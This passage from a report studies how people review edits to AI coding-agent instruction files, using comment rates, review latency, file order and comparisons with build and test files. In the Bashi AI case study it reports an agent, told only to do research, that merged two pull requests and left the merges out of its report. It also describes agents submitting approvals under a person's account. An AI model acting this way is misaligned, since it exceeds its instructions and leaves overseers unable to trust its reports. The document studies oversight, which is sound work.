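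Much of the gap between 4.4% and 16% probably comes from differences in definitions. The 383 pull requests included some that nobody had commented on, which Yang and colleagues left out. A single objection might also count as a substantive comment without amounting to a discussion. The smaller count excluded people who replied only to an AI reviewer, even if the reply was about the instruction file. The choice of projects may also matter, since these 100 files came from some of the most popular repositories on GitHub. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, because the margin of error on 17 of 383 runs from about 3% to 7%.

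The two studies report different rates of human discussion of these edits, but both rates are low, even in projects with plenty of potential reviewers.

### Edits that skip pull requests

A developer can make several commits to AGENTS.md in one pull request, so the drop from 760 commits to 383 pull requests doesn't mean that half the edits skipped review. Assuming that each commit belongs to no more than one pull request, anywhere from 0 to 377 commits could have bypassed pull requests.

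No published study appears to report what share of instruction file edits go through pull requests. Zarzycki counted commits without reporting how many came through pull requests, and Yang and colleagues looked only at pull requests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared agents' traces in commits with their traces in pull requests and found almost entirely different sets of agents. The pull requests were more often for new features, and the commits were more often for maintenance. If routine updates to instruction files also tend to go into the shared code without a pull request, studies of pull requests miss many of them.

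The nearest substitute is a study of ordinary software packages. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined up to ten recent updates for each of the most downloaded packages in Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. They traced the changed lines back to commits and counted a commit as reviewed if any of these was true:

- GitHub had a review on record for its pull request
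- one account opened the pull request and a different one merged it
- one account wrote the commit and a different one added it to the repository
- an outside review tool had left its mark

In the median update, a second account had handled only 27.2% of the changed code. (The similar 27.6% figure is a separate measure, the share of pull requests with a substantive comment.) Even 27.2% is a generous estimate of review, because about 40% of the commits counted as reviewed had no GitHub review on record and qualified only because a second account was involved. Updates tended to have either very high or very low coverage. Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low coverage to small groups of maintainers who review outsiders' code but not each other's.

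They also looked at what had gone unreviewed in updates where nearly all the code had been reviewed. Two common kinds were commits copied from another branch, where somebody had already reviewed them, and commits that changed only configuration or documentation. A maintainer who thinks of AGENTS.md as documentation would probably push edits to it without review too. But the data is from 2021, before these files existed, so it can't show what percentage of edits to them go unreviewed. A team that needs that figure will have to count its own edits.

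### Counting in your own repository

GitHub's programming interface provides everything needed. The requests below go in order, with the capitalised words standing for the repository's details.

```
/repos/OWNER/REPO/commits?path=AGENTS.md    commits that changed the file
/repos/OWNER/REPO/commits/SHA/pulls         pull request behind a commit
/repos/OWNER/REPO/pulls/NUMBER/files        all files it changed
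/repos/OWNER/REPO/pulls/NUMBER/comments     comments on lines of the diff
/repos/OWNER/REPO/pulls/NUMBER/reviews      approvals and other verdicts
/repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/NUMBER/comments    general discussion
```

The first request covers one path at a time, so the team has to repeat it for CLAUDE.md, skill files and any instruction files in subfolders. The team should also search for old file names, because a path's history doesn't follow renames.

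According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commits*, the second request lists the merged pull request that introduced a commit. An empty result for a commit on the main branch suggests that somebody pushed it directly. A few of these are worth checking by hand, since a commit imported from another repository could look the same. Some of the remaining commits usually share a pull request, so the next step is to remove duplicate pull requests.

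The list of changed files shows which pull requests edited the instruction file alongside other changes and which only added instruction text. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments* explains that a review comment belongs to a portion of the diff, so comments on the instruction file are easy to find. Somebody still has to read the general discussion, where a reviewer may have written "are we sure about the new test command?" without attaching it to a line. The team should remove the author's own comments and sort the rest by whether they came from people, AI reviewers or tools. GitHub labels many automatic accounts as bots, but some AI reviewers may post from ordinary accounts, so the team should also check the account names.

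The remaining step is to decide which comments evaluate the instruction and which only approve or describe it. One repository will rarely have more than a few dozen comments. Two people should label them separately and compare their labels, because borderline cases are common.

Here is how it might come out for the online shop after a year.

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Commits that changed AGENTS.md | 40 |
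| Commits with no pull request | 12 |
| Pull requests containing the other 28 commits | 20 |
| Ride-alongs among those pull requests | 14 |
| Pull requests where a person commented on AGENTS.md | 7 |
| Pull requests where a person's comment was substantive | 4 |

The shop can report that 30% of its commits to the file bypassed pull requests and that 20% of the pull requests drew a substantive comment from a person. It shouldn't multiply these percentages, because the first is a share of commits and the second is a share of pull requests. To get a single figure, it can count how many of the 40 commits were in the 4 pull requests with a substantive comment. If there were 7, then 17.5% of the commits were in such pull requests.

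Twenty pull requests give only a rough estimate. A count of 4 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, so a rise to 6 the next year could easily be luck. The 12 direct pushes are more useful because the shop can look into why each one happened.

A team can also find out whether reviewers who leave no comments read the edits, which outside researchers can't. When somebody approves an instruction edit without commenting, a colleague can ask them within a day or two what the edit changed and whether they had checked it. Ten of these conversations wouldn't give a precise percentage, but they would probably be enough to tell whether the team's reviewers generally read the file or scroll past it.

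## Reading review times and approvals as evidence of attention

A team can ask its own reviewers what they read, but an outsider has only what the platform recorded, such as when a pull request opened, who approved it and when it merged. A slow review is not necessarily a careful one, and an approval does not necessarily mean that somebody looked.

### What review latency measures

Review latency is the time from opening a pull request to its first review or its merge. Suppose a developer at the online shop proposes a new 976-word AGENTS.md.

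| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The developer opens the pull request |
| Monday 14:10 | A colleague starts reading |
| Monday 14:20 | The colleague approves |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The developer merges |

The pull request received its first review after 5 hours 20 minutes and was merged after 25 hours. The colleague spent ten minutes of that time on the file, and the rest was waiting. The pull request's history doesn't show when those ten minutes began. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) focuses on the wait between approval and merge, when there is usually nothing left to review.

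Review times for code written by people range from hours to days. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes at Google, where review is compulsory. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for first feedback on small changes and about five hours on very large ones. The whole process took a median of under four hours. The analysis excluded changes that had no reviewer, so it doesn't show how often changes were reviewed.

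Other organisations are slower. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* cites an earlier comparison of projects at Microsoft, AMD and elsewhere, in which reviews typically took about 24 hours. The paper also reports that Chromium asks reviewers to respond within 24 hours, excluding weekends, while Blender allows three working days. A Blender reviewer who responds on the third day has met the deadline, but may have spent five minutes or two hours on the change.

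Review times generally depend a good deal on the project. *Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021) modelled latency across a large sample of GitHub projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, summarises such research as relating a pull request's wait to its size, the contributor's track record, the maintainers' workload and the automatic checks. Of these, only size much affects how long the change takes to read. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found no type of code change that merged faster than the others, which would be surprising if reading took up most of the time.

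### Agent-written pull requests

Russo analysed 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests that several earlier studies used. They came from popular repositories between late December 2024 and July 2025. Of those that merged, 57.7% merged within six minutes of opening. Merged pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

These figures cover agent-written pull requests in general, most of which probably didn't involve instruction files. Nobody has published the same figures for the ones that did.

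A pull request closed in six minutes may still have been reviewed carefully. Pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer using the agent. That developer may have read the diff on their own machine before opening the pull request, and the six minutes would not include that time. Some of the merges were also automatic. Russo avoids the term "decision time" because the records don't show whether a person or a bot closed the pull request.

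The 2.2-hour figure is no better as a measure of human care, because the comment that put a pull request in this group could have come from a bot or from the author. The figure shows only that pull requests with some recorded activity stayed open longer.

The comparison with human pull requests is more informative. Agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as human ones. Some of that gap may again be due to developers having already read the agent's work, but people who write code by hand have also read their own code.

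Latency also varies between agents. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) used the same pull requests and found a median time to merge or closure of under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. Differences in how carefully reviewers read the code are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The agents work in different repositories, and Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, so someone else has to deal with their pull requests. Russo estimates that about two-fifths of the variation in latency lies between repositories, even after accounting for the pull request, the agent and the repository characteristics he could observe.

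### What reading time can rule out

At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, the shop's new 976-word file takes just over four minutes to read. The 818 words of instructions in Zarzycki's median project would take about three and a half.

Checking whether the file is accurate adds to the four minutes it takes to read. Suppose the file makes 60 statements and the reviewer checks 20 of them against the repository, at a minute each. A check might involve opening `package.json` to confirm the Node version or looking for a folder. The review now takes 24 minutes. A reviewer who started as soon as the pull request opened and approved it six minutes later would have had time to read the file once and check one or perhaps two statements.

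With a small edit, a quick approval could come from a reviewer who knows the project well or from one who clicked without looking. For example, a line that replaces `npm test` with `npm run test:unit` takes a couple of seconds to read. A reviewer who knows that the server runs the full suite on every pull request can approve it properly in under a minute, while one who doesn't know might need ten minutes to find out.

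If timestamps show that a long file merged in less time than it takes to read, nobody read all of it between the proposal and the merge. A longer interval doesn't show whether anyone read it all.

A team can use this to pick out edits worth asking about. For each pull request, someone divides the number of added words of instruction text by 240 and compares the result with the time between the last push that changed the file and the approval. Starting from the last push is better than starting from when the pull request was opened. If an author opens a pull request on Monday, rewrites AGENTS.md on Wednesday afternoon and gets an approval two minutes later, measuring from the opening would give a review time of two days.

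Some edits that fail this test will have been adequately reviewed, since the reviewer may have seen a draft or helped write the text. The test is useless for most small edits, because they take only a few seconds to read and any approval takes longer than that.

### Where attention goes within a change

Reviewers don't divide their time on a pull request evenly between its files. Bacchelli reports in *Code review effectiveness* that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer starts with the first file the tool shows, and that almost 40% of moves between files go to the next one in the list.

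Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position in a review affects which bugs reviewers find. They gave 106 participants a change of five short Java files to review in a tool much like GitHub's. The participants didn't know that two of the files each contained a bug. One was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, contradicting the comment above it. The other was a missing `break`, which made the program charge UK customers the wrong shipping cost. For roughly half the participants, the file with the discount bug came first and the one with the shipping bug came last. For the rest, the researchers swapped the two files.

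| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper's main result is for the discount rule, where the odds of finding the bug were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds compare successes with failures, here 34 to 22 against 18 to 32, so the figure sounds more dramatic than the fall in the success rate from 61% to 36%. The smaller difference for the missing `break` could easily be chance. Position may matter more for some bugs than for others, but two bugs aren't enough to tell.

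In the same experiment, the first file was on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. The two files with bugs were only about 45 lines long. Code takes much longer to read than prose, and the reviewers were probably diligent, since the researchers had dropped anyone who both left no remarks and finished in under ten minutes. Most participants said afterwards that a file's position had made no difference to them.

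Fregnan and colleagues saw a similar pattern outside the experiment. Across 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files nearer the top received more comments, even after allowing for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

Instruction files in the top folder should benefit from this. GitHub lists files alphabetically by path, so an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md there will usually come before anything in `services/` or `tests/`. In the shop's pull request called "Fix rounding in refunds", the reviewer would probably see the changed line of AGENTS.md first. An instruction file deep in a subfolder doesn't have this advantage.

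Many pull requests in Yang and colleagues' sample drew comments only on files other than the instruction file. If instruction files tend to come first, position can't explain this, and it's more likely that reviewers think the instruction file matters less. Bacchelli reports that developers also see test code as less important than production code, and that when a review includes both, test files are only about half as likely to be discussed. In an experiment that put the tests first, reviewers became far more likely to find a bug in them and no less likely to find one in the production code. Nobody has run this experiment with instruction files.

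The number of files also matters. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests with at least two files each and found that each additional file was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. At that rate, a file in a five-file pull request, the size of Yang and colleagues' median ride-along, has about 24% lower odds of a comment than one in a two-file pull request. Larger pull requests may differ in other ways too, so splitting one up wouldn't necessarily remove the whole difference.

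The same study found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix later. Comments may still help, because complicated files attract both comments and bugs, which could hide the benefit of good reviewing. The study also used a crude measure of bugs, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. It counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to touch it included a fix to it, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message, and 57% of the files met that definition.

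### Is review of agents' work getting better or worse?

Three recent studies seem to disagree about whether people are keeping up their review of agents' code.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged agent pull requests with no human review | Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Fell from over 50% to about 14% |
| *Habituation at the Gate* | Reviews by people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests | January to July 2025 | Approvals rose and comments fell |
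| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Agent pull requests with no review by a person or an AI | December 2024 to July 2025 | 61%, but 29% in repositories that also had human pull requests in the sample |

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, reports the most encouraging result. By early 2026, the share of agents' merged pull requests that nobody had reviewed had fallen to about the same level as for people's pull requests, where it had stayed near 14% throughout. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then begun to treat it like anyone else's.

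However, agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's only if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, rather than as the author. In the same data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. If the developer counts as the author, agents' work gets less independent review than people's. For judging oversight, the developer should count as the author, because they chose the task, want it finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

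Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Median latency rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 even as these reviewers approved more and commented less. The researchers think the pull requests were mostly waiting in a longer queue, so the rise is poor evidence that reviewers were taking more care.

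The researchers considered three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers had learned which agents to trust, they were overloaded, or they had fallen into a habit of approving. They favour habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would have had the same effect, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on and more reason to approve. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

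In the same repositories, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone. They had changed how they treated agents, whether or not they had good reason to.

Other evidence makes the good reasons more plausible. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. They left fewer comments, but the comments had not become shorter, more repetitive, less specific or less likely to contain a request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites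 an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The third study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, shows how much the review rate depends on which repositories are counted. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests, 39% had a recorded review. In the repositories with human pull requests available for comparison, 71.1% of agent pull requests had one, against 65.5% of human ones. The overall rate is much lower because it includes many repositories where pull requests are rarely reviewed.

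The slight advantage for agents mostly disappears when AI reviewers are excluded. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. These similar rates overstate how alike the reviews were, because 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests.

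The Carnegie Mellon researchers describe their result as the opposite of Yu and colleagues', but both could be right. The Carnegie Mellon study measures whether anyone reviewed a pull request, while Yu and colleagues measure how people behave when they review one. A project could go from merging half its agents' work without review to reviewing nearly all of it, with each review a little less thorough than before. The study periods also barely overlap. Yu and colleagues' data ends in July 2025, about when unreviewed merges begin to fall, so it can't show whether approvals kept rising as review became more common.

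None of the three studies reports on instruction files separately, so the trend for those files could differ from the trends they report. The clearest lesson for measuring it is to count the pull requests in which someone other than the person who launched the agent took part. This count is harder to collect than an approval rate or a median latency, but it is a much more direct measure of oversight.

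### When an agent submits the approval

All these counts assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how that stopped being true at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit analysis software. Manji is the technical lead and one of the company's three engineers. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted its records to show that a second person had approved every change.

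From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced that rule on the main branch. By 16 October, 263 changes had merged, excluding routine bot updates, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

The team had meant the process to work this way. One agent reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the automatic checks had passed and entered the approval. Sometimes the agent passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which. The 71 approvals therefore can't be counted as cases in which no person looked, because nobody, including the person whose name is on them, can now find out whether anyone did.

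The other 192 changes had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but agents were involved in those reviews too. One engineer told Manji that agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then goes through their findings and decides what to post. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The pull requests changed a total of 1,325 lines in 56 files. The changes may have been read earlier, and the records can't show how closely anyone read them.

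This is a problem for counts of substantive comments as well as approvals. A detailed objection that an agent wrote and a person posted looks the same as one the person thought of. Yang and colleagues sorted comments by account, so they would have counted any such comments in their sample as human review. Data from early 2026 and before probably contain few of them, but the problem will grow as more reviewers work this way.

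Approval records also omit the conditions reviewers attach. In October, one of the engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. Similarly, if an engineer approves an edit to AGENTS.md with the comment "fine once the test command is right", GitHub records an approval of the edit with the wrong command still in it.

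Time to merge was no guide to how carefully the team at Bashi AI reviewed changes. The median time from opening to merge rose from 1.0 hour before the team began working under the approval rule to 21.7 hours afterwards. Manji doesn't read much into the increase, because the company also reorganised its checks, began merging changes one at a time and worked through a backlog. To an outsider, it would look as if the team had started taking review seriously, but during the same period agents submitted every approval that Manji's account gave to a colleague.

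The company also had files very like instruction files. When an agent did something it shouldn't have, the team could add a standing correction for later agents to read. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 of these corrections. Three had a technical mechanism to enforce them, seven had a partial one and 35 were only text. Text instructions had already failed in August, when an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The agent's report didn't mention the merges, and Manji found out from a routine query.

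Manji mainly recommends giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from a person, so that the record at least shows who gave it. The record wouldn't show what that person had read, which Manji could find out only by asking.

In a short questionnaire, both engineers rated whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. One gave 3 out of 5 and the other gave 4. The first explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." That engineer described the work as shifting from reading code to making decisions, such as whether to block a change or open a separate issue. Approving a change again took almost no effort if an update had left its diff the same.

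The two engineers largely agreed on when review had mattered. The first described a test that had passed the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The second said that review helped when the reviewer tested the change against something outside the diff, such as extreme values, and added little when the reviewer only read the diff. Answers from two people at one company aren't enough to establish what makes review work, especially when they are answering their technical lead.

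Their answer fits instruction files well, though. At the online shop, a reviewer could read `npm run test:unit` for an hour without learning that it skips the payment service. Running the command and checking which tests it lists would take about a minute.

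## Comparing with build, test and configuration files

Before AGENTS.md files existed, reviewers were already skipping other important files, such as tests and build files (which tell a tool how to turn source code into a working program). Both are well studied. If reviewers neglect instruction files for the same reasons, that research can help explain why and suggest what might change it.

### Build files

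*Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) compared comments on build files with comments on tests and on production code, the code that users run. The researchers collected 502,931 change sets, roughly equivalent to pull requests, from Qt and Eclipse, two large open-source communities. Both use Gerrit, a platform built around compulsory review. The researchers kept only merged changes that touched at most 50 files and had a reviewer other than the author, and they ignored comments by bots and by the author of the change.

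| How the files arrived | Build files with a comment | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build files and production code together | 7.2% | 14.2% | |
| Build files and tests together | 6.6% | | 12.5% |
| One type of file alone | 5.9% | 16.6% | 12.5% |

Reviewers commented on build files about half as often as on code. The 16.6% comment rate for production files may be too high, because the paper's count of production files without comments implies 11.5%. The rate for build files is far below either figure.

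Reviewers commented slightly less often on build files changed alone than on those changed alongside production code, even though the build files had their full attention. However, changes to build files alone may also be more routine.

The researchers then read 500 comments on build files and found that 29.6% pointed out a defect. Earlier studies had found about 14% for production code and 9% for tests. Part of these gaps arises because Nejati and colleagues left out replies and found no purely social comments. Matching the categories shrinks the gaps to about 10 percentage points for production code and 18 for tests.

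Although a larger share of the comments on build files concern defects, reviewers may point out fewer defects per build file than per production file. When build files and production code changed together, every 100 build files drew about 22 comments and every 100 production files about 77. If the original defect shares apply to all these comments, about 6 of the comments on build files and about 11 of those on production files concerned defects.

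Nejati and colleagues also interviewed nine developers, four of them build maintainers. Eight of the nine thought that reviewing build files was at least as important as reviewing other files, but eight also said that most developers pay build files little attention. One described build tools as a "necessary evil" that developers ignore until they need them. Seven blamed a lack of expertise, and all four maintainers said that most of their colleagues had no interest in acquiring it. Six complained about weak tools. One maintainer preferred better tools to better-informed colleagues, because the tools would remain after the colleagues left.

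Eight of the interviewees said that significant build changes always go to the maintainers and that other developers rarely get involved. Such a project may have one or two people who review build files well and many who have stopped looking at them.

### Test files

*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 300,000 reviews from Qt, Eclipse and OpenStack, three open-source communities that use Gerrit. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 68,892 pull requests from six GitHub projects. Both studies counted only reviews with at least one comment, so their percentages are much higher than those for build files.

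| Study | How the files arrived | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spadini and colleagues | Together | 43% | 29% | 1.90 |
| Spadini and colleagues | Alone | 44% | 48% | 0.86 |
| Sun and colleagues | Together | 36% | 27% | 1.54 |
| Sun and colleagues | Alone | 39% | 38% | 1.05 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that production files were more likely to draw a comment. In both studies, reviewers were more likely to comment on production code than on tests when a change included both, but the difference nearly disappeared or reversed when a change included only one. Changes to tests alone may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are able to discuss tests and give production code priority when they see both.

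Test files didn't seem to deserve less attention than other files. Spadini and colleagues built a model to predict which files would later have defects, and of the nine factors it used, whether a file was a test helped least.

Their interviews with 12 developers offer a better explanation. One developer said that managers call about bugs in production but not about bugs in tests. Five said they sometimes don't read the tests at all and only check that the author has included some. Others found tests hard to review because the tool showed only the changed lines and made it awkward to switch between a test and the code it covers. One pointed out that tests are nearly always new text, so the reviewer has to understand them from scratch instead of asking why a line changed.

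The replication also found a preference for production code, but it was weaker and varied considerably between projects. The odds of a comment at VSCode, Microsoft's code editor, were nearly three times as high for production files as for test files in the same pull request, while at TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, they were about the same for both. In pull requests that changed both kinds of file, 74% of first comments were on production code, and reviewers were more likely to start there when more of it had changed.

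Sun and colleagues also compared reviews before and after the projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically on every pull request. Across all six projects, the balance of review comments between production code and tests didn't clearly change. When the researchers excluded VSCode as an outlier, the odds ratio rose immediately by about 39%, then showed no further trend. This evidence is weaker because they excluded the project after seeing the results, but reviewers at Pandas and Spark, two data-processing projects, began commenting on a smaller share of changed test files.

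The researchers think that automation replaced some human review in those projects. The same could happen with instruction files, but it would be less justified, because a passing test suite is no evidence that an edited line in AGENTS.md is correct.

### Infrastructure, workflows, dependencies and documentation

All three studies left out some or all configuration and documentation files. Nejati and colleagues counted only production, test and build files. Spadini and colleagues excluded README, JSON and configuration files, and Sun and colleagues dropped pull requests that changed only documentation or configuration. AGENTS.md most resembles these excluded files, and there is much less evidence about how people review them.

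Infrastructure code, the files from which a tool sets up servers, networks and access rights, would be a particularly useful comparison because a small edit can have large effects. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) note in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* that a change can open a network path or grant a permission as soon as someone applies it. But Bessghaier, Ouni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards understanding code review practices for infrastructure-as-code* that little was known about how developers review infrastructure code.

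*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) counts reviews and comments on pull requests that changed both an application and the infrastructure it runs on. In AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests, those that touched automation scripts averaged 4.24 comments from people or tools other than the author. Those that touched continuous-integration files, which define the automatic checks on each pull request, averaged 2.93. In a second dataset, the two groups averaged 3.42 and 0.88 review rounds, respectively.

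These counts suggest that scripts prompt more discussion than workflow files. But they include comments on the whole pull request, so they can't show whether either type of file gets less attention than application code. A reviewer might have left all four comments on the application and none on the script.

Many other studies of configuration report merge rates, which don't measure how carefully developers review changes. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that projects merged 58.67% of Copilot's pull requests that changed workflow files and 40.92% of its other pull requests. The paper suggests that reviewers may have looked more closely at the workflow changes or that Copilot may have been better at writing them. A third possible reason is that reviewers approved the workflow changes with little scrutiny.

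There doesn't appear to be a comparable count of comments on dependency updates, which move a project to a newer version of a library. Bots such as Renovate and Dependabot propose many of these updates. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that people at nf-core, a community that shares scientific software, merged 98.46% of Renovate's pull requests and 72.13% of Dependabot's, but these rates don't show whether anyone read the updates.

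Researchers have studied what reviewers write about documentation, but no study seems to compare how often reviewers comment on documentation and on code. The nearest evidence comes from Imtiaz and Williams, who found that commits changing only documentation or configuration were a common kind of unreviewed commit in otherwise well-reviewed packages.

### Whether instruction files fare worse

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 37.9% of people's pull requests and 50.2% of agents' receive no review comments. A low comment rate on instruction files is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from other kinds of files.

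Sun and colleagues' GitHub study of tests is the closest match for Yang and colleagues' sample, since both include only pull requests that drew comments. Among the 882 pull requests in Yang and colleagues' sample that only people reviewed, 47% had a comment on at least one instruction file. But pull requests in the full sample average 1.9 instruction files each. If these 882 have the same average, the share of individual files with a comment could be as low as 24%. Sun and colleagues' figures were 27% for tests that arrived with production code and 36% for the production code.

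Instruction files may therefore get about as much discussion as tests do. This is a rough comparison between different projects, and Yang and colleagues counted some bare approvals as comments. Still, it gives no reason to think reviewers neglect instruction files much more than they have long neglected other supporting files.

The comments are also similar in content. At most 22% of people's comments on instruction files raised one of the five correctness concerns, such as a wrong fact or a broken command. That is closer to the share of comments about defects in build files than in tests, although the categories don't match exactly.

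### How far the comparison holds

Instruction files seem to have the same low status as tests, probably for a similar reason. Customers never see AGENTS.md, so a mistake in it affects only the developers until it causes a mistake in the product.

Instruction files also reach reviewers in much the same way as these other files, alongside production code. Of the ride-along changes that Yang and colleagues found, 39.3% also changed build or dependency files, 39.2% changed tests and 25.4% changed workflow files. After the production code, a reviewer may therefore have several kinds of supporting file left to read, including the instruction file.

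For all three kinds of file, developers have only weak ways to check that a change is correct. Running a test shows whether it passes, but not whether it checks the right thing. For build files, all nine developers said the way to test a change is to run the build. One was happy to rely on this, reasoning that any serious mistake would break the build. A Qt maintainer was more cautious, saying a successful build showed only that the change was "maybe" fine. Instruction files don't have even this partial check.

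**Anyone can read an instruction file**, which should make it easier to review than a build file. Someone who has never learned CMake, a common build language, will struggle to understand a CMake file, but any developer at the online shop can understand "Run `npm run test:unit` before every commit". The lack of expertise that seven of the nine interviewees blamed should therefore be less of an obstacle.

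However, a reviewer can understand a sentence in AGENTS.md without knowing whether it is right for the project. A reviewer who can't follow a build file knows to ask a maintainer, but the same reviewer may feel qualified to approve an edit to AGENTS.md without asking the colleague who knows what the unit tests leave out.

Instruction files often fail silently, which makes review harder because nothing prompts developers to look at them again. If someone misspells the test command in a workflow file, the next pull request fails and somebody quickly fixes the spelling. If the same misspelling is in AGENTS.md, an agent gets an error, finds the right command and carries on, and the next agent has to do the same.

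The contrast is weaker for other faults. If the developer replaces `npm test` with `npm run test:unit` in the workflow file, the checks still pass and nobody gets an alert, just as with AGENTS.md. Silent configuration failures can also have far worse results. Nejati and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour after an incorrect setting reactivated old code.

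Tests are a closer parallel to instruction files, because a bad instruction can hide a bug in much the same way as a faulty test. Spadini and colleagues cite research that found bugs in the tests of about half the projects it examined. Most of these bugs made tests fail on correct code, which wastes time but gets noticed. Others let tests pass despite real bugs in the code.

Shanto and colleagues classified 48.2% of changes to Copilot instruction files as reactive, a category that covers fixes prompted by an agent's error or a code review. Some teams evidently do trace bad behaviour back to these files, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults they never trace.

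**A model interprets instruction files.** Given the same inputs, a build tool follows a file the same way each time, but an agent weighs each instruction against everything else in its context. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the prompt that Codex gives its model. The prompt describes AGENTS.md files as a source of "instructions or tips" and ranks direct user requests above them. So if a developer at the shop asks for the full test suite, Codex should run it regardless of the edited line. If the next developer doesn't ask, Codex may run only the unit tests.

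A reviewer therefore has to predict how a line will affect many different sessions, and can't find out by trying it once. But agents can recover from some mistakes that would stop a build tool, as they did with the stale test folder in pyflow, so missing a typo or a wrong path does less harm. They can't recover in this way from a plausible instruction that is wrong for the project, because following it produces no error.

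Instruction files seem closer to tests than to build files. Reviewers can read them without special training but tend to put production code first, and every check can pass despite a fault. If that's right, reviewers will probably discuss instruction edits more when they are submitted separately from code, as they do with tests. If reviewers' lack of knowledge matters more, a separate pull request will help as little as it did with build files. Nobody has yet published the comparison that would settle this, although Yang and colleagues probably have most of the data needed.

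## Estimating how many faults an attentive reviewer finds

Even a reviewer who reads every line of an edit to AGENTS.md will miss some of its faults. The share of faults a reviewer finds is the detection rate. Nobody seems to have measured it for instruction files, so an estimate has to start from experiments on code and adjust for the differences between code and instructions.

### How to measure a detection rate

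Researchers plant faults in a change they believe is sound and count how many each reviewer reports. The ten lines proposed for the online shop's AGENTS.md would make a small experiment of this kind, since nine of them have a fault. If 20 developers reviewed the edit, with nine faults each to find, and made 72 of the 180 possible reports, the detection rate would be 40%. A separate rate for each fault would be more useful, since 15 of the developers might notice the wrong folder in line 1 while only two object to logging the whole refund request in line 7.

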